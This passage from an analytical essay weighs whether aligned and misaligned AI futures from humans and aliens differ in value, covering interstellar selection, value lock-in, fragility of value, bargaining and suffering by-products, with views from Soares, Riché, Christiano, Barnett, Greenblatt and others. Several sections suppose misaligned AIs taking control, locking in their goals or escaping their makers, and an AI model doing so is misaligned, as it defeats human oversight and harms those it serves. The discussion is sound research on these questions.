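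High speeds may take only a small share of a civilization's resources, though. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilization can turn matter into energy with no losses. The mass of one solar system would then be enough to send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to every star in a supercluster at 96% of the speed of light. At that speed, no rival could gain more than 12% in volume by going faster. A commenter under Buhler's post thinks the strength of selection between civilizations depends mainly on how easily they can reach such speeds. If small black holes could power spacecraft, the commenter argues, even a civilization with only a slight interest in expansion would spread at nearly the speed of light.

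The distance between the starting points matters too. Suppose two neighbors can't take each other's territory and one expands 1% more slowly. In unlimited, non-expanding space, the faster one eventually surrounds the slower one, which keeps a sphere with a radius about 50 times their starting distance. If they started 10 light-years apart, the radius is about 500 light-years, a small part of one galaxy. If they started a billion light-years apart, it is about 50 billion light-years. Neither could travel that far in our universe, so the faster one never surrounds the slower one.

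A small advantage can therefore decide a race between groups from the same solar system but barely matter between civilizations in distant galaxies. Sandberg similarly finds that when two groups start at the same time and place and know each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. Delay also matters more when rivals are close. A civilization that spends 1,000 years deciding what it values before it launches loses only about 0.0003% of the volume it could have settled within a billion light-years at near light speed. A group with rivals on its own planet could lose almost everything by waiting that long.

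### Settling first and choosing later

Civilizations with very different aims could expand at the same speed. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* cites Carl Shulman's 2012 argument about two civilizations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible.

A Eudaimonian probe needs everything a Locust probe needs, plus an instruction to create happy lives once the settling is over. Both must carry a capable AI, star maps and a large library of technology, so the instruction adds almost nothing to the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that it might slow the probe by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Even if the two started only 10 light-years apart, the Locusts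 would have to travel trillions of light-years to surround the Eudaimonians, and the expansion of the universe puts such distances far out of reach.

The Locusts' remaining advantage is that they would burn a whole galaxy for the slightest gain in speed. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for as long as this gained them more than it used up. The Locusts would accept a trade that the Eudaimonians refused only when few unclaimed galaxies were left. Sandberg also expects speed to take only a tiny part of the resources within reach. But he thinks rivals who have all hit the speed limit might waste more, because each could still launch extra probes for more chances to win.

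Buhler extends the reply to other aims, arguing that any agent can settle space first and pursue what it values later. He finds Shulman's version thought-provoking but far from unassailable. If it holds, selection doesn't favor a paperclip AI, a pi AI, or an AI that wants happy lives over the others. It works mainly against agents that object to part of the process, such as one that hates to cause "space pollution", which is Buhler's example.

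A reader's comment under the post develops this point with a hypothetical case in which a civilization can reach the highest level of technology only by covering half its planets with computer chips. Civilizations that can't bear to do this will lose to those that can. The commenter's more realistic example is a technology that requires computer programs that suffer. A civilization with scruples about this can take another route to the same technology if there is one. Otherwise, its scruples put it at a disadvantage, even if it postpones its other aims.

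Settling first also works only if settlers can keep what they take. Sandberg assumes they can, because an owner could destroy its resources before an invader got any use out of them. That threat would not deter an invader that wanted something other than the resources. If attack were much easier than defense, the Eudaimonians could not safely turn to happy lives once every galaxy had an owner. They would have to keep up with the Locusts in weapons, and selection would continue long after the race for territory ended.

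### Locking values in

Value lock-in is the point after which the goals that steer a civilization no longer change. Buhler notes that if lock-in comes before expansionist groups can gain influence, selection within the civilization stops and only selection between civilizations remains.

Machines could copy their goals far more accurately than living things copy genes. Suppose each copy of a goal has a one-in-a-million chance of damage during a journey. A probe that carries three independent copies and follows the majority goes wrong only if at least two are damaged, which happens about three times in a trillion. Shulman used such error correction to argue that mutation would have little effect. Error correction would not stop a probe from reinterpreting an undamaged goal, which seems a more likely source of change in an AI that spends millions of years learning and redesigning itself.

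Hanson is more doubtful that civilizations can escape selection. Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' goals and habits will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In *On Evolved Values*, the only escape he sees is to stop evolution. He thinks this would require a strong government over the whole civilization and would work only until that civilization met other expanding ones. A single AI that controlled its planet before the first launch could provide this coordination. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that AIs protect their terminal goals, it would also have a reason to provide it.

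One commenter under Buhler's post thinks selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter argues that strong selection requires many different agents competing for a long time, and that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. The commenter admits Earth is a single example. Buhler replies that the relevant race hasn't begun, since nobody is settling space yet. He imagines an AI that takes orders from two groups and helps each in proportion to its size. One group wants to expand whatever the consequences, and the other only if it can do so safely. The cautious group either loses the race or joins the reckless group and gradually loses influence within it.

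This scenario requires an AI that leaves its makers in charge and their values free to change. A misaligned AI that has taken control may lock in its own goals immediately. Selection within a civilization could therefore change the values of civilizations that kept control of their AI more than the goals of AIs that took over. An aligned AI would try to prevent any drift its makers would regret, so the risk of such drift is greatest for makers whose AI only follows their current orders.

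### Aligned and misaligned AIs under the same pressure

A probe's speed does not depend on whether its makers would approve of its goal, so competition strong enough to make misaligned AIs alike would also act on aligned ones. Suppose that by human standards an aligned human-made AI leads to a future worth 100, an aligned alien-made AI to one worth 40, and two misaligned AIs to futures worth 2 and 0. If all four use up 90% of their resources in a race, the values fall to 10, 4, 0.2 and 0. The gap between the aligned outcomes shrinks from 60 to 6 and the gap between the misaligned ones from 2 to 0.2, so the aligned gap is still 30 times as large. If selection also replaced every surviving goal with a desire to spread, all four futures would be about equally worthless, which would make the second statement of the claim true and the first false.

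There is little evidence for such a strong effect. It requires short hops, changeable values and open territory over a very long period, and a civilization that lacks any one of these largely avoids it. Selection between civilizations is harder to avoid but much weaker. It leaves little territory to AIs that want only a few paperclips, care only about their home planet or discount the future steeply. This would slightly narrow the wide range of misaligned values that Aldred expects. Suppose misaligned AIs are equally likely to have any of two million goals, and half of these goals give no reason to expand. The chance that two AIs share a goal is then one in two million among all of them and one in a million among those that expand. What the expanding AIs do with their territory still depends on the goals that training gave them.

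## How far aligned outcomes differ between civilizations

If competition is as weak as it seems, an aligned AI would still pursue what its makers wanted after it had settled its region. Two aligned futures could then differ in worth because their makers want different things, and because pursuing even slightly different values may lead to very different outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats these as separate questions, since people who disagree now might agree after long reflection, and people who still disagreed slightly might be happy with each other's ideal futures. Aligned outcomes are far apart only if differences survive reflection and each side would consider the other's ideal future much worse than its own.

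### Losing one part of human value

*Value is Fragile* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, is the best-known argument that small differences in values can make outcomes much worse. It argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. Human value has many parts, and losing just one of certain parts would ruin the rest. A mind that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship, but not actual friends, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

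*Complexity of value*, a page on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialing a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend. As with proxy goals, whether the comparison holds depends on how the parts of value combine. If an alien civilization scores 80% on each of ten things humans care about, its future is worth 80% of the best possible if value is the average of the scores, but only 11% if value is their product. A zero on any one of the ten would then make the future worthless. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the best futures are fragile, partly by treating value as a product of factors.

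Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this view is provincial because a galaxy full of strange beings with their own goals might be wonderful. Like Soares, he would welcome that galaxy but regards the wish for it as a human value. He sees no reason to expect one unless someone who wants it has the power to create it. Human boredom, for example, makes people seek novelty for its own sake. Most possible agents would explore only as long as it helped them achieve their goals, then repeat the best option they had found.

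The argument is strongest for AIs whose goals could be almost anything. Aliens went through natural selection, so they may share the parts of human values that matter most. Yudkowsky himself lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among a few important human qualities, and thinks humans might want to befriend a species that had evolved just these few. If an alien species has a 90% chance of having each of the three, independently, it has a 73% chance of having them all. At 50% each, the chance is 12.5%. How much aligned outcomes differ therefore depends both on how fragile value is and on which traits evolution tends to produce.

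### Soares on alien minds

Soares doubts that evolution usually produces consciousness. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, as opposed to few, at 1:2 or 1:3. These odds assume that his understanding of consciousness has no huge mistakes, and he thinks there is about a 25% chance that this assumption is wrong. This implies a 50% to 56% chance that his understanding is sound and few species are sentient, and a 19% to 25% chance that it is sound and many are.

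Soares argues that a powerful agent need not be conscious. He imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets time unless the universe fills up with paperclips. From outside, the machine would seem to plan brilliantly and defend itself well, although it doesn't think. Soares believes that consciousness arose from accidents of human evolution, and that people expect to find it everywhere because they understand other minds through empathy. The example shows that effective behavior is possible without experience, but it is weak evidence about evolved creatures, which have to solve problems with brains. Soares also doesn't set out the theory behind his odds.

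Unconscious aliens could still have some worth by his standard. He thinks humanity might, on reflection, prefer a universe of unconscious creatures with a rich history and culture to an empty one. He guesses that the most common aliens are unconscious but have enough in common with humans to be a kind of kin. He ranks unconscious aliens that fill space with copies of a simple pattern second, conscious kin third, and conscious aliens that fill space with such copies last.

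Concern for outsiders may also be uncommon. Soares thinks humans have it because our ancestors' success depended on people beyond their close relatives, they couldn't calculate how each interaction affected their reproductive fitness, and there wasn't time for selection to narrow their concern again. He guesses that most aliens would trade with humans grudgingly but kill them if humans were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly.

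He therefore expects value to drop sharply at each step from humans with aligned AI, to humans who never build superintelligence, to a random alien species with aligned AI, to misaligned AI. The second drop alone may span orders of magnitude. He still thinks the average alien future would be much better than an empty region, and that sentient sadists are rare.

### Riché's case for similarity

Riché comes close to the opposite conclusion in another post from 2025. He looks at the people who shape what a civilization does in space, defined as the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilization's traits. On Earth, this group might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand. He also weights civilizations by the resources their descendants will take, so those that are rare or slow to expand hardly count.

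These people, he argues, come out of a series of contests in which the winner takes most of the prize:

| Contest between | Likely winners, according to Riché |
|---|---|
| Forms of life | Life based on carbon and water, because it appears early and often |
| Planets | Worlds large enough to keep an atmosphere and moving continents, but not so large that thick air blocks the light |
| Species | The first one capable of building a technological civilization, probably a social land animal with a large brain and the ability to grasp objects |
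| Regions and countries | Places with productive farming, cheap energy and easy trade, and later those with economic and political freedom |
| Companies | Technology firms that improve their products quickly and measure results rigorously |
| Individuals | Capable and ambitious people, often from wealthy backgrounds, with influence over the first superintelligent AIs |

Riché adds that natural selection can reward helping relatives, returning favors, earning a good reputation, and belonging to close networks or cooperative groups. It would probably do so on other planets too. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) similarly treats all of morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation among animals, societies or AIs.

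Economic problems could have the same effect. Every civilization has scarce resources and large projects that tempt some members to let others do the work, which favors norms against freeloading. Anyone who delegates a task has to worry that the other party is hiding something, which favors honesty and accountability. Hunger and injury would presumably feel bad to any creature that evolved feelings, because creatures that avoided them left more descendants.

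His last premise is that we should assume humanity is typical. Nobody can predict how a species' traits will affect the value of its future over billions of years, so only strong evidence that humans are unusual would justify expecting them to do much better or worse than others. Riché guesses that other civilizations produce 0.95 to 0.99 times as much value per unit of resources as humanity would. His 50% range for this ratio is 0.90 to 1.05, and his 80% range is 0.25 to 2. He calls these figures speculative and acknowledges that his post argues for similarity without reviewing the arguments against it.

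One such argument is that the contests select for ability more than for values. A planet's size and a species' ability to grip objects help determine whether the species reaches space, but they are weak evidence of what it will want there. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) accepts that all life in the universe has presumably evolved to compete for resources, but still warns that almost every aspect of aliens' psychology may be unrecognizable to humans. A species might also cooperate only as a means to an end, keeping every promise to its trading partners while caring nothing for anyone who has nothing to trade.

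Even identical psychology would not guarantee shared goals. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) distinguishes selfish aliens, who maximize their own interests, from universalist aliens, who value the same things equally wherever they occur. If two selfish species each filled a region with happy members of their own kind, each would regard the other's region as worthless, while a universalist who cared about happiness would value both regions equally. Bostrom similarly points out that if superintelligent AIs each want high reward for themselves, one AI's success does nothing for the others.

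Riché's ratio, like the alien average in his three-case model, mixes aligned and misaligned outcomes. If misaligned futures are worth nothing, and humanity has a 25% chance of an aligned future worth 1 while aliens have a 50% chance of an aligned future worth 0.5, both averages are 0.25. The ratio is then 1, even though an aligned alien future is worth half as much as an aligned human one.

### Equal on average, different in fact

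"Similar" can mean that two civilizations have the same expected value, or that their actual futures turn out about equally good. Riché argues that civilizations have the same expected value, while the claim that aligned outcomes lie far apart is about how good their actual futures turn out to be.

If two civilizations' futures are each worth either 0 or 1, with even odds and independently of each other, both have an expected value of 0.5, so Riché's ratio is 1. But half the time, one future is worth 1 and the other 0. If the aliens' chance of success is 48.5% instead of 50%, the ratio is 0.97, in the middle of Riché's guess, and the two outcomes still differ half the time.

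| Each civilization's chance of a future worth 1 | Expected value | Chance that the two futures differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2% |

All three rows have a ratio of 1. The futures in the last row nearly always match, but only because both are nearly always worthless. Misaligned outcomes could be alike for the same reason, even if aligned outcomes from equally promising civilizations differ.

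Riché's 80% range reflects his uncertainty about how the averages compare, so it doesn't measure this spread either. Even if the range narrowed to a single number, civilizations would differ from each other as much as before.

Riché lists several sources of uncertainty, including ignorance about consciousness and about what is worth pursuing, and the difficulty of predicting chaotic events over billions of years. The first two concern facts that are the same for every civilization. If a future's worth depended only on whether computers can be conscious, two civilizations that filled their regions with digital minds would both succeed or both fail. Chaotic events in distant galaxies are independent, so they make actual outcomes differ more. The more of our uncertainty is about shared facts, the better Riché's argument supports similar actual outcomes, as well as similar average ones.

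Someone who knows nothing about other civilizations may need only the average outcomes to decide how much to spend on protecting humanity. But even if two civilizations had the same average outcome, their actual futures could still differ considerably.

### Reflection and moral truth

Civilizations with different starting values might come to agree. Bostrom mentions the view that sufficiently enlightened individuals all arrive at the same preferences. He also suggests that societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might converge on shared values. Human societies haven't converged so far, but he considers that weak evidence against future convergence because these technologies would change so much.

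According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), some researchers who study the ethics of alien life similarly claim that ideas about justice and widening moral concern can extend to extraterrestrials and even to AI. But aliens would not necessarily accept a principle that covers them.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that even humans would all converge. They argue that people agree about health and wealth today largely because these help with almost any aim. Advanced technology would let people pursue their final aims much more precisely. For example, a life designed for the most pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left, which someone who values satisfied preferences would consider a poor result.

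They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 meters in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If both directions are random, the average distance between them is about 1.27 times the distance each has walked, or roughly 13 meters in the first case and 127 miles in the second. If reflection works this way, present agreement is mostly a sign that people haven't reflected much yet. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers toward the same place.

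A moral truth that any sufficiently thoughtful mind could discover might lead civilizations to agree. Without one, Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is unlikely because too many choices are open. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. They would also need similar methods of reflection, including similar views on how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to let an argument move them from their starting position. Aliens would start with different intuitions and perhaps with experiences no human has had.

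Moral truth might not be enough to make aligned outcomes converge either. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning the ones that would lead them to sacrifice too much, and if they don't, a civilization could accept the truth without changing how it acts. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the truth, if there is one, to seem strange to most people. Aligned AIs would follow it only if their makers would want them to.

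The Constellation fellow who tested language models on cosmic norms suggests that agreement might cover only a few principles. The candidates are keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that matters, prioritizing the prevention of extreme suffering, cooperating with comparable agents, and avoiding irreversible choices. These would rule out many of the worst futures but would not determine whether a future contained friendship, play or art. The fellow asks whether a civilization could follow all the principles and still create a place nobody would enjoy living in.

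The fellow also questions whether alien minds would be rational in a way that leads to shared norms. Octopuses and dolphins are well adapted to their environments without building anything like human technology, and an alien species might plan very well yet lack some moral concepts. Such cases are also hard to judge because the human idea of a rich or complex future may just describe a human future.

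### Bargains between civilizations

Civilizations could agree on what to do even if their values never converge. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. For aligned civilizations, the most important kind of compromise would be to use resources in ways that both sides value highly. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both.

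Bargaining could bring outcomes together. Suppose two civilizations each control one region. Each values a region at 1 if its own ideal future fills it, at 0 if the other's does, and at *h* if a mixed future does. Without a bargain, each civilization gets a total of 1, all from its own region. If both regions adopt the mixed future, each civilization gets 2*h*, so both gain whenever *h* is more than 0.5. With *h* at 0.9, each total rises from 1 to 1.8, and the difference in value between the two regions falls from 1 to 0. With *h* at 0.4, both civilizations refuse the bargain and the difference stays at 1.

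Very similar values don't guarantee a high *h*. Two people who value worship above all else, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect civilizations to gain little from each other if they always want more resources and have precise ideas about how to use them. A mixed future would then be nearly worthless to both.

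Bostrom thinks human values are easier to satisfy than this, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. People with that preference might give up many galaxies for modest improvements elsewhere. But such bargains require each side to care what happens in the other's region, so selfish civilizations would have little reason to make them.

Distance is another obstacle. The Constellation fellow points out that messages between civilizations take so long that a negotiation may consist of one exchange, and that each side may be able to check only what happens near the border. Bostrom suggests that civilizations could coordinate without contact by predicting each other's choices, but prediction becomes less reliable the more their minds differ. If one side is much stronger, it may dictate the terms.

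Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts reliable, which would remove one of these problems. But binding commitments also help an agent that threatens to create things the other side hates. Carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the gains from trade, especially for anyone who thinks bad things count for more than good ones.

### When the asymmetry disappears

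Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities. Reflection might lead almost no one to the same view, it might lead humans to the same view but not aliens and AIs, or it might lead many humans, aliens and AIs to the same view. They consider convergence among humans alone the least plausible, because what humans have in common seems too vague to lead them all to the same precise ideal.

This is a serious problem for the claim that aligned outcomes differ much more than misaligned ones, because the second possibility is the one that best supports that claim. The table shows how a person who had no part in building any of the AIs might rate the outcomes. The first three rows leave out bargains and assume that this person would see little value in a future unless its makers shared the person's values almost exactly.

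| View | Aligned human-made AI | Aligned alien-made AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans converge | High | Low | Large |
| Humans and aliens converge and act on the result | High | High | Small |
| Hardly anyone converges | Low | Low | Small |
| Many kinds of flourishing are nearly as good as possible | High | High, if most aligned aliens flourish | Small |

In the third row, small disagreements ruin a future and humans never resolve theirs. An AI that faithfully serves one group of humans would then produce a future that delights its makers, but most other humans would consider it nearly worthless and have little reason to prefer it to an alien one. Extreme fragility was the best argument for the first half of the claim, but it also weakens that half for most people.

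The standard is easier to meet on the fourth view. A participant in Forethought's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts people who think a great future must be recognizably human with those who think it should be radically different from humanity today. Aligned aliens would probably disappoint the first group but could satisfy the second if their civilization was worthwhile in its own way. Someone concerned mainly with preventing suffering might also see little difference between two aligned futures if neither contained much of it. Carlsmith notes that this kind of value is hardly fragile, because most goals don't lead to intense suffering.

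If reflection leads AIs to the same values as humans and aliens, an AI that escaped control might come to want what its makers would want on reflection. It would then count as aligned, and the only misaligned AIs left would be those that never reflected on their goals or ignored the result.

None of these views has strong enough support to dismiss the asymmetry. Soares takes a position between the extremes, that humans agree closely enough to share a great future but aliens share only part of what makes it great. This is plausible if the important ingredients are things like consciousness, sympathy and a taste for novelty, which nearly all humans have but some evolved species may lack. Aligned outcomes would then range from nearly worthless to very good by human standards, and the average could still be close to Riché's figure if humanity's own prospects were equally mixed.

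## Whether misaligned outcomes are equally good or bad

Misaligned AIs with unrelated goals would still be interchangeable in value if nearly all the futures they created were worth nothing. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked other people who think about AI alignment whether the value of a misaligned AI's world "rounds to zero" or is still substantial. Some researchers think it rounds to zero. Others expect perhaps a fifth of the value an aligned AI would achieve, and a few expect something worse than an empty universe.

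### The case for almost nothing

Soares is about 90% confident that if humanity produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He attributes human consciousness to evolutionary accidents, including at least one shortcut that a better reasoner would not take. He thinks such shortcuts may be rare among evolved aliens and are very likely rare among misaligned AIs.

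He also warns against inferring experience from behavior. Suppose the morally important part of a sneeze were the silent thought "I sneezed" that follows it in people. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons, but this wouldn't show that they have the thought. Similarly, an AI that protects itself from damage might lack whatever makes human pain matter.

The remaining 10% is mostly Soares's doubt about his own theory, and that doubt applies to AIs of every origin. If no misaligned AIs are conscious when the theory is right, and half are when it is wrong, then a given misaligned AI has a 5% chance of being conscious. Learning that a misaligned AI from Earth was conscious would show that the theory is wrong, which would raise the chance for an alien-made AI from 5% to 50%.

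An unconscious AI could still fill its region with conscious beings if it wanted to. The argument that the region would have almost no value therefore also depends on the AI not wanting to do this. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* similarly allows that an AI with very alien values might do nothing of value.

### Christiano's good successors

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which misaligned AIs people should be happy to see flourish. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% of the future under an aligned AI.

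Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's own existence has moral value from whether its preferences would lead to a good future. People might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it a galaxy. He thinks the preferences matter much more in the long run. Even if the objects an AI wanted to make happened to be conscious and have good experiences, he would not expect much value from them, because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

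Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to humanity's children, as optimists often do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing some strange goal derived from profit. He also worries that developers will make AIs that are better than people at seeming human, which would make sympathy a poor guide to an AI's worth.

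Christiano's example of a good successor is a simulated civilization. Its creators would simulate Earth and let evolution run until it produced a society slightly less mature than their own. They would then test whether this society, in their position, would hand control to another one rather than risk extinction, and would give control only to a society that passed. If all civilizations followed this plan, the considerate ones would in effect swap homes, while the rest would gain nothing. Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly difficult way to make an AI, but the example suggests two conditions for a good successor. Its values should come from a process much like the one that shaped its makers, and it should treat other civilizations as its makers would want others to treat them.

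Ordinary training probably does not meet the first condition. Soares considers a less demanding imitation of evolution, in which developers keep AIs in a large pen and reward them for multiplying. He expects this to bring developers almost no closer to a future as good as one an average alien species would create, because AIs differ so much from living things and the developers would get many details of the pen wrong. A commenter told Christiano that predicting whether a simulated society is considerate might be about as hard as alignment itself.

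Another commenter objected that an AI good enough to be a successor is aligned, whatever its makers intended. That is true under the definitions used here if its makers would want the result on reflection. The definitions therefore exclude unintended outcomes that the makers would want from the misaligned group, which makes the remaining outcomes more alike.

Christiano guessed that letting a misaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every misaligned AI's future is worth a quarter of an aligned one's, and misaligned AIs are interchangeable. It could also mean that one in four does as well as an aligned AI and the rest achieve nothing, so two independent misaligned AIs would differ completely 37.5% of the time. Christiano's question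 about which AIs make good successors fits the second interpretation better.

### Barnett's case for higher value

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that misaligned AIs are not clearly worse than aligned ones by the standards of total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of all beings. An AI that wants paperclips could enjoy making them, just as a person who wants a luxury watch can be happy to get one, even though wanting a watch is no nobler than wanting paperclips.

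Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people believe that humans and octopuses are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness evolved at least twice in very different nervous systems. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and an AI could process information that way too.

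He adds that humans are not very utilitarian themselves. Most want to leave nature as it is, even where a data center could support huge numbers of conscious AIs, and few want to create new conscious beings for their own sake. If an aligned AI gives people what they want, it will create most of its conscious AIs because they produce goods efficiently. A misaligned AI would face similar efficiency questions and might create about as many.

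This argument compares aligned with misaligned AI, but it also applies to misaligned AIs from different planets. If conscious workers are the most efficient way to run a factory on Earth, they are probably the most efficient way elsewhere too. Barnett's view therefore gives some support to the idea that misaligned outcomes are similar in value, without implying that they are worthless.

### Replies from Shah and Greenblatt

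The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Barnett with a simple model. In it, an agent could form a million sets of values from human moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI that weighed all human values equally would give Shah's a weight of one in a thousand, while a misaligned AI with a random selection of the million would give them, on average, a weight of one in a million.

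The model can include an alien-made AI, which might give Shah's values no weight if it had no human moral concepts. The difference between a weight of a millionth and zero is tiny compared with the difference between a thousandth and a millionth. An AI could therefore inherit human concepts from its training data and still be nearly interchangeable, for Shah, with an AI that had never encountered them.

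Ryan Greenblatt, unlike Barnett, expects nearly all value to come from agents who are trying to create it, because lives designed to be good could contain far more value per unit of computing than the lives of workers. Suppose an AI spends 10% of its computing power on conscious workers, whose lives contain a thousandth as much value per unit as the best possible lives. Its region achieves 0.01% of its potential value. A second AI that spends 1% on such workers achieves 0.001%. The first outcome is ten times as good as the second, but both are close to worthless compared with what an aligned AI would achieve. Greenblatt thinks that even two agents who wanted to maximize good experiences could differ a hundredfold in how much good they produced, because they might disagree about which experiences are best.

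Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether an AI creates it for itself or for others, so an AI that made itself intensely happy could produce a great deal of value. Greenblatt thinks current training methods are more likely to make AIs care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagree less in their overall estimates than in their arguments. In another discussion, Greenblatt guessed that an AI that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control, compared with 50% to 90% for evolved aliens. Barnett put misaligned AI at 15% of the value of aligned AI, but his figures also reflect special concern for people alive today. He found it strange to rank aliens above AIs, since AIs learn from human data and aliens do not. A misaligned AI made by aliens has neither advantage, because it neither evolved nor learned from human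 data.

In his answer to Neyman, Greenblatt attributed about half of the value of a misaligned AI's future to what the AI wants. The rest would come from bargains with distant civilizations it never meets, which might give it something in return for creating things they value. If misaligned AIs of every origin could make the same bargains, the value from bargains would differ little between them.

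### Suffering as a by-product

Wei Dai replied to Greenblatt that a misaligned AI's control of the universe could easily have negative value. His best guess is that it would, partly because he gives some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. He also worries that such an AI would manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, or that attempts to bargain would lead to destructive threats. Greenblatt doubts that extortion would affect more than 5% of the resources that matter, and guesses that gains from trade would be larger, at around 10%.

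In response to Christiano, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he thinks an AI that makes only paperclips could be much worse than human extinction in a nuclear war. He said this depends partly on "suffering subroutines", which are parts of an AI, or workers it creates, that suffer while doing their jobs.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain how an AI could cause a lot of suffering without wanting to. Animals evolved pain because it guides behavior, so pain may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence that needed robots or software agents might give them pain for the same reason. Humans evolved to empathize with each other, but an AI without equals might have no use for empathy and so no reason to look for a kinder design. The amount of suffering also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer.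 Suffering workers may be uncommon if suffering requires a particular kind of self-image, but if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might run enormous numbers of them by accident.

Shah gives a reason to doubt the analogy with animals. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain helps it learn. In current AI training, a separate process changes the network after it acts, and the network never receives the reward as an input. Pleasure and pain might therefore solve a problem that AIs don't have. Shah thinks there is about a 20% chance that something like this is right. A commenter under Barnett's post adds that a smart AI could foresee damage without pain, but that fear and stress might still be useful to it.

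Whether workers that can feel are efficient is an engineering question with much the same answer on every planet, although different kinds of AI may face different versions of it. The number of workers depends more on the AI's goal. An AI that makes paperclips needs workers until it runs out of matter, while an AI that calculates digits of pi keeps computing for as long as its energy lasts, so any suffering in the work could go on much longer. Because this difference comes from the AIs' goals, it would be just as large if both came from Earth.

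### Near misses

An AI that cares about nothing its makers cared about has no special reason to create beings like them, but an AI whose alignment is almost right might. Reducing Suffering's *Near miss*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, warns that such an AI could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. In some of these cases, people who promote their values more successfully make the future worse by those same values.

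Kokotajlo's example is an AI that aims to preserve the human species but shares no other human values. He bets that it would be far worse than extinction in a nuclear war, because it would need to keep people alive but would have no need to keep them healthy or happy. Another commenter replied that the most efficient method would be to keep people unconscious in self-sustaining containers, since people who suffer might try to kill themselves. On that view, the future would be roughly worthless instead of terrible. An AI that also had to keep people awake would be closer to what its makers wanted, but possibly much worse for the people.

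Soares's point that overlapping values make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely applies to near misses as well as to evolved aliens. If near misses are common, the value of misaligned outcomes is spread widely on both sides of zero. It clusters near zero if most failures discard nearly everything of value, except where they produce suffering as a by-product.

The two species' near misses might also differ in whether they involve suffering. Humans can suffer, so a near miss by humans could easily involve beings that suffer. Some advanced aliens may have no feelings, and a near miss by such a species might fill a region with distorted versions of its society in which nobody feels anything.

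Suffering can also follow from successful alignment. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that cares only about humans, or about minds enough like theirs, and ignores the suffering of all others. This AI would be aligned if its makers, even on reflection, cared only about their own kind. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make our neglect of suffering permanent.

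### Four moral standards

How similar two misaligned outcomes are in value depends on what counts as good. The table compares a human-made misaligned AI with an alien-made one that controls the same resources.

| Standard | Both AIs lose nearly all their makers' concerns | Both are near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and suffering, whoever feels them | Close, unless one goal requires many more feeling workers | Possibly far apart, in either direction |
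| Satisfaction of any mind's preferences | Close on average | Close on average |
| Human-specific goods | Both about zero | The human-made AI is usually better |
| Prevention of extreme suffering | Close if the by-products are similar | Possibly far apart, and the human-made AI may be worse |

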